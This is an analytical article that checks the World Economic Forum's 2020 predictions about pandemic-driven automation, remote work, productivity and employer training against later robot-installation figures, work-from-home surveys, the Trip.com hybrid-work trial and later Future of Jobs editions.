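The federation's earlier counts show about 420,000 installations in 2018, slightly under 400,000 in 2020, more than 500,000 in 2021 and then around 550,000 a year until 2024. Installations rose by a little over 40% between 2018 and 2025, after more than doubling in the five years before 2018. The rise from 2020 to 2025 was larger, at more than 50%, but 2020 was a weak year, and some of the jump in 2021 probably came from orders that companies had postponed.

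China also buys about half of the world's new industrial robots, and its government was encouraging factories to automate long before COVID-19. There is less sign of a boom in the United States. The International Federation of Robotics' *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026) put US installations at 38,000 in 2025, an 11% rise that it described as a recovery. That was still fewer than the total of about 40,000 that American companies installed in 2018.

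The World Economic Forum noted in the 2023 edition of the report that the number of robots per 10,000 workers had nearly doubled in five years, to 126. But that figure, from the International Federation of Robotics, was for 2020, so most of the increase came before the pandemic.

Industrial robots are only part of automation. They work mostly in factories, while many of the 2020 predictions were about hotel check-in, shops and toll roads. The robot figures don't include cashless toll systems or software that processes invoices. Some companies and industries may well have automated faster because of the virus, as the Pennsylvania Turnpike did. But the robot figures show no sign of a lasting worldwide acceleration, which agrees with the Forum's 2023 survey.

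### Generative AI came later

Generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, has since changed what companies can automate, but it spread after most countries had lifted their lockdowns. In 2023, the World Economic Forum cited research suggesting that language models could already automate 15% of tasks, and perhaps 50% with additional software to correct their weaknesses. These estimates don't show what companies were actually using the models for.

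The pandemic may have made generative AI easier to adopt, because companies that had moved their documents and customer service online had more material for an AI system to work with. But the technology came from years of research on language models and large investments in computing power, and it would almost certainly have arrived without COVID-19. If an insurer now uses AI to answer customers' questions and hires fewer people, the result may resemble the Forum's 2020 forecast, but it is poor evidence that the pandemic was the cause.

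## What did employers plan for remote work, digital tools and training, and what followed?

The pandemic clearly changed where people work, but there is little evidence that it sped up automation. In the World Economic Forum's 2020 survey, 84% of companies planned faster digitalisation and 83% planned more remote work. Fewer had plans for training, with 42% wanting to digitalise it faster, for example by using online course providers, and 35% wanting to speed up their training programmes in general. Only 4% planned nothing specific.

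The Forum didn't measure how digital the companies already were, so the 84% figure is hard to check. Remote work is easier to check because researchers have been counting the days people work from home since 2020.

### The 44% figure

The World Economic Forum's 44% figure for remote work probably describes 2020, although some of the report's wording makes it sound like a plan for the future. In chapter 1, the Forum gives 44% as the average share of workers who were able to work remotely during the crisis, and adds that another 24% could not do their jobs at all. The remaining 32% were presumably still going to their workplaces. But in the same chapter the Forum also calls the 44% a sign of "an aspiration" to expand remote work, and in the executive summary it wrote that employers had "the potential to move 44% of their workforce to operate remotely".

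It is also higher than the Forum's own estimates of how many jobs people could do from home.

| Countries | Jobs people could do from home | After adjusting for internet access |
|---|---|---|
| High-income | 38% | 33.6% |
| Upper-middle-income | 25% | 17.8% |
| Lower-middle-income | 17% | 10% |
| Low-income | 13% | 4% |

The survey's average is above 38%, even though it covered companies in India and Indonesia as well as in rich countries. This is probably because the survey left out small firms and informal work, and large companies have more office staff. Executives may also have counted people who could do only part of their job at home.

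The Forum based the unadjusted estimates on work by the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman. They used O\*NET's descriptions of US occupations to decide which ones people could do entirely from home, ruling out those that mostly involve driving or working outdoors, for example. The next step is to count the workers in each occupation. *The Effect of Remote Working on Regional Waste* (2026), a study of South Korea, does this for each district. It multiplies each occupation's home-working score by its number of workers, adds up the results and divides by the total number of workers. A district with 300 accountants scored 1, 200 sales staff scored 0.5 and 500 drivers scored 0 would have a share of 400 out of 1,000, or 40%.

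This method treats an occupation as the same everywhere, so an accountant in Dhaka who keeps paper ledgers gets the same score as one in Chicago. This probably makes the estimates for poor countries too high. The adjustment for internet access corrects part of this and reduces the low-income figure by more than two-thirds. On the other hand, the estimates count only jobs that people can do entirely from home, and leave out jobs they could do from home two days a week.

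The Forum's endnote credits the adjusted figures to a paper about robots and routine jobs, which looks like a mistake. *Who on Earth Can Work from Home?*, a World Bank study also in the reference list, is a more likely source.

### How much people work from home now

*The Global Persistence of Work from Home* (Aksoy, Barrero and colleagues, 2025) reports that people in the United States worked 5–7% of paid days at home in 2019. The share reached nearly 60% in the spring of 2020 and was about 28% by mid-2023. The investment site Zacks reported 24.9% for November 2025, from a monthly survey of US residents. So home working has fallen by more than half since the first lockdowns but is still about four times as common as before the pandemic.

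For other countries, the best source is the Global Survey of Working Arrangements, run by the same group of economists. Aksoy and colleagues asked full-time workers with degrees where they had worked on each day of the previous week, counting only days of six hours or more. In the 22 countries that took part in each of the last three waves, these workers averaged 1.6 days a week at home in 2022, 1.33 in 2023 and 1.27 in the winter of 2024–25. The last figure is about a quarter of a five-day week, and the decline had almost stopped.

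Canada had the highest average in the latest wave, at 1.9 days, followed by the United Kingdom at 1.8 and Finland at 1.7, according to the World Economic Forum's *These 6 nations work from home the most*. India, Germany and the United States each averaged 1.6. Most Asian countries averaged between half a day and one day, according to *Working from Home in 2025*, a summary from Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR.

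India's figure is a good reason not to apply these averages to all workers. It comes from 793 graduates who had signed up to take online surveys, while most Indians work in farming, small shops or other jobs they can't do from home.

The length of lockdowns seems to explain little of the difference between countries in home working. In one study cited in *A new equilibrium* (2025), a country with about six more months of strict lockdown had only 0.08 more days of home working a week, or roughly one extra day every three months. Zarate, Barrero and colleagues (2025), in *Why Working from Home Varies Across Countries and People*, found that cultural individualism accounted for 29% of the variation between countries, more than any other factor. These correlations don't prove that culture is the cause, but they suggest that once lockdowns had made people try remote work, how much of it lasted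 depended mostly on factors other than the lockdowns.

Official US figures look lower because they count people instead of days. In 2023, 13.8% of workers usually worked from home, up from 5.7% in 2019, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Remote Work in 2026* (2026). Their number rose from about 9 million to more than 22 million. These figures exclude someone who spends three days a week in the office and two at home. The share is much higher when it includes everyone who ever works at home. About 75% of Americans whose jobs allow working from home do so at least some of the time, according to the Pew Research Center.

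Suppose an office has ten employees. One always works from home, five work from home two days a week, and four never do. Then 10% of employees usually work from home, 60% do at least sometimes, and 30% of all workdays are worked from home. All three figures are correct, but news reports often confuse them.

Estimates of remote work also depend on how it is measured. *Mapping the Midweek Mountain* (2026), a study of where people spend their working hours, estimated that 35.3% of workdays were spent at home in 2019, several times the share in US surveys. It may have counted people who were at home for other reasons. It still found the same pattern of a large rise after 2019 and only a partial fall by 2023.

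Employers were therefore right to expect much more remote work than before the pandemic. The 44% is harder to judge because it refers to workers who could work remotely, not to days worked remotely. If 44% of a company's staff worked at home half the time, 22% of its workdays would be at home, which is close to the recent US figure.

### Did remote work make people less productive?

In 2020, the World Economic Forum reported that 78% of executives expected the current way of working to harm productivity, including 22% who expected strong harm. Only 15% expected no effect or a positive one. But "the current way of working" meant working at home in a pandemic, often with children whose schools had closed, and many companies had never managed staff remotely. The Forum pointed out these problems. The answers are therefore weak evidence of what executives thought about remote work in normal times.

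Aksoy and colleagues note that research since then has found both gains and losses in productivity. The studies they cite include an earlier experiment by Nicholas Bloom and others at the Chinese travel company Ctrip, where call-centre staff who worked at home four days a week got 13% more done. Another, by Michael Gibbs and others, followed IT professionals whose company sent them home in 2020. They worked longer hours without producing more, and their productivity fell by 8–19%. This is closer to the situation the executives were asked about, so their doubts may have been justified at the time.

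The best evidence on hybrid work, in which people split the week between home and office, comes from a later trial at the same company, now called Trip.com. Bloom, Ruobing Han and James Liang studied 1,612 employees in engineering, marketing and finance for six months in 2021 and 2022. Employees with birthdays on odd-numbered dates could work from home on Wednesdays and Fridays, while the others came in every day. Birthdays are unrelated to job performance, so any later difference between the groups was probably due to the policy.

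In a trial described in Bloom's slides, which Kadence (2025) published, hybrid work reduced the rate at which people quit by 35%. The researchers compared performance reviews for up to two years and found no significant difference. Before the trial, managers had expected hybrid work to lower productivity by 2.6% on average. Afterwards they thought it had raised productivity by 1%.

This is much stronger evidence than a survey of opinions, but it comes from one company, and Liang is Trip.com's chairman. The staff still spent three days a week together in the office. The result is weak evidence about companies where people never meet, or about new employees who need to learn from colleagues.

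Replacing staff is expensive, so the lower quit rate helps to explain why employers kept hybrid work even if it did not make people more productive. In a survey for the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025), employers ranked remote and hybrid work sixth among ways to attract and keep staff. Employees ranked it fourth among their reasons to stay in a job.

### What employers planned for training

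Employers in 2020 expected half of all employees to need reskilling by 2025, and about 40% of workers to need six months of it or less. The World Economic Forum reported that 94% of business leaders expected staff to learn new skills on the job, up from 65% in 2018. This is the cheapest kind of training for a company, and the figure doesn't show whether employees would get any time for it. Companies planned for their own departments to deliver the largest share of organised training, at 39%, with online platforms delivering 16% and outside consultants 11%.

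Online courses became much more popular during the lockdowns. Coursera told the Forum that four times as many people had sought out courses on their own between April and June 2020 as a year earlier. Employers' provision of courses had grown fivefold and enrolment through government programmes ninefold. But many people had unusual amounts of free time in those months, and enrolling in a course is much easier than finishing one.

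The Forum also wrote that unemployed people had put "greater emphasis" on digital skills, but this is true only in comparison with people who had jobs. In its table of Coursera enrolments, data science fell from 28% of unemployed learners' enrolments in 2019 to 18% in 2020, and computer science also fell slightly. Information technology rose only from 5% to 7%.

### What happened to training after 2020

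The later editions asked similar questions, although of different companies.

| Edition | Workers expected to need training | Core skills expected to change | Training received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 50% by 2025 | 40% or 44% by 2025 | 42% take-up |
| 2023 | 60% by 2027 | 44% by 2027 | 41% of staff |
| 2025 | 59% by 2030 | 39% by 2030 | 50% of staff |

The 2020 report gives two figures for the share of workers' core skills that employers expected to change. The executive summary gives 40% for workers who stay in their roles, and chapter 1 gives 44% for employees in general. The different groups may explain the gap, but the World Economic Forum doesn't say so. The figure in the 2023 edition was 44%, so expectations either rose or stayed the same, depending on which 2020 figure is right. By 2025 the figure had fallen to 39%, which the Forum suggested could be partly because companies were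 training more people. Nobody measures how many core skills actually change, so these forecasts can't be checked.

The training figures are more concrete, but the 42% take-up in 2020 is ambiguous. Employers that year offered training to 62% of their staff and planned to raise this to 73% by 2025. If 42% of all employees took part, there was no progress by 2023, when 41% had completed training. If 42% of those offered training took part, they made up only about 26% of all employees, and the rise to 41% was large. By 2025 the share who had completed training had risen to 50%, with increases in nearly every industry. This is probably a real improvement, though it relies on employers' own reports, and a short safety course might count as much as a year of retraining.

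Employers expect 11 in every 100 workers to need training by 2030 but not get it. Some workers may also not want the training companies offer, which could be one reason take-up was low in 2020. In the 2025 edition, employers ranked training second among ways to attract and keep staff, but employees ranked it only seventh among their reasons to stay.

It is even less clear what happened to people whose jobs disappeared. Employers hoped to move 46% of displaced workers into other roles in the same company according to chapter 1, or 50% according to chapter 3. The later editions don't report how many actually moved. In 2025, 51% of employers planned to move staff from declining to growing roles, but that is a share of companies, not of displaced workers. Employers also expected to retrain and redeploy 19% of workers by 2030, including people whose jobs were never at risk, and 41% of employers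 planned to cut staff whose skills had become obsolete.

Employers also still report missing skills. In the 2025 edition, 63% named skills gaps as a barrier to transforming their business, up from 60% in 2023. The 2020 edition asked a narrower question, and 55% named skills gaps in the local labour market as a barrier to adopting new technology. The increase in training may not have kept up with what companies wanted, or companies may find it easier to blame a shortage of skills than to offer higher pay.
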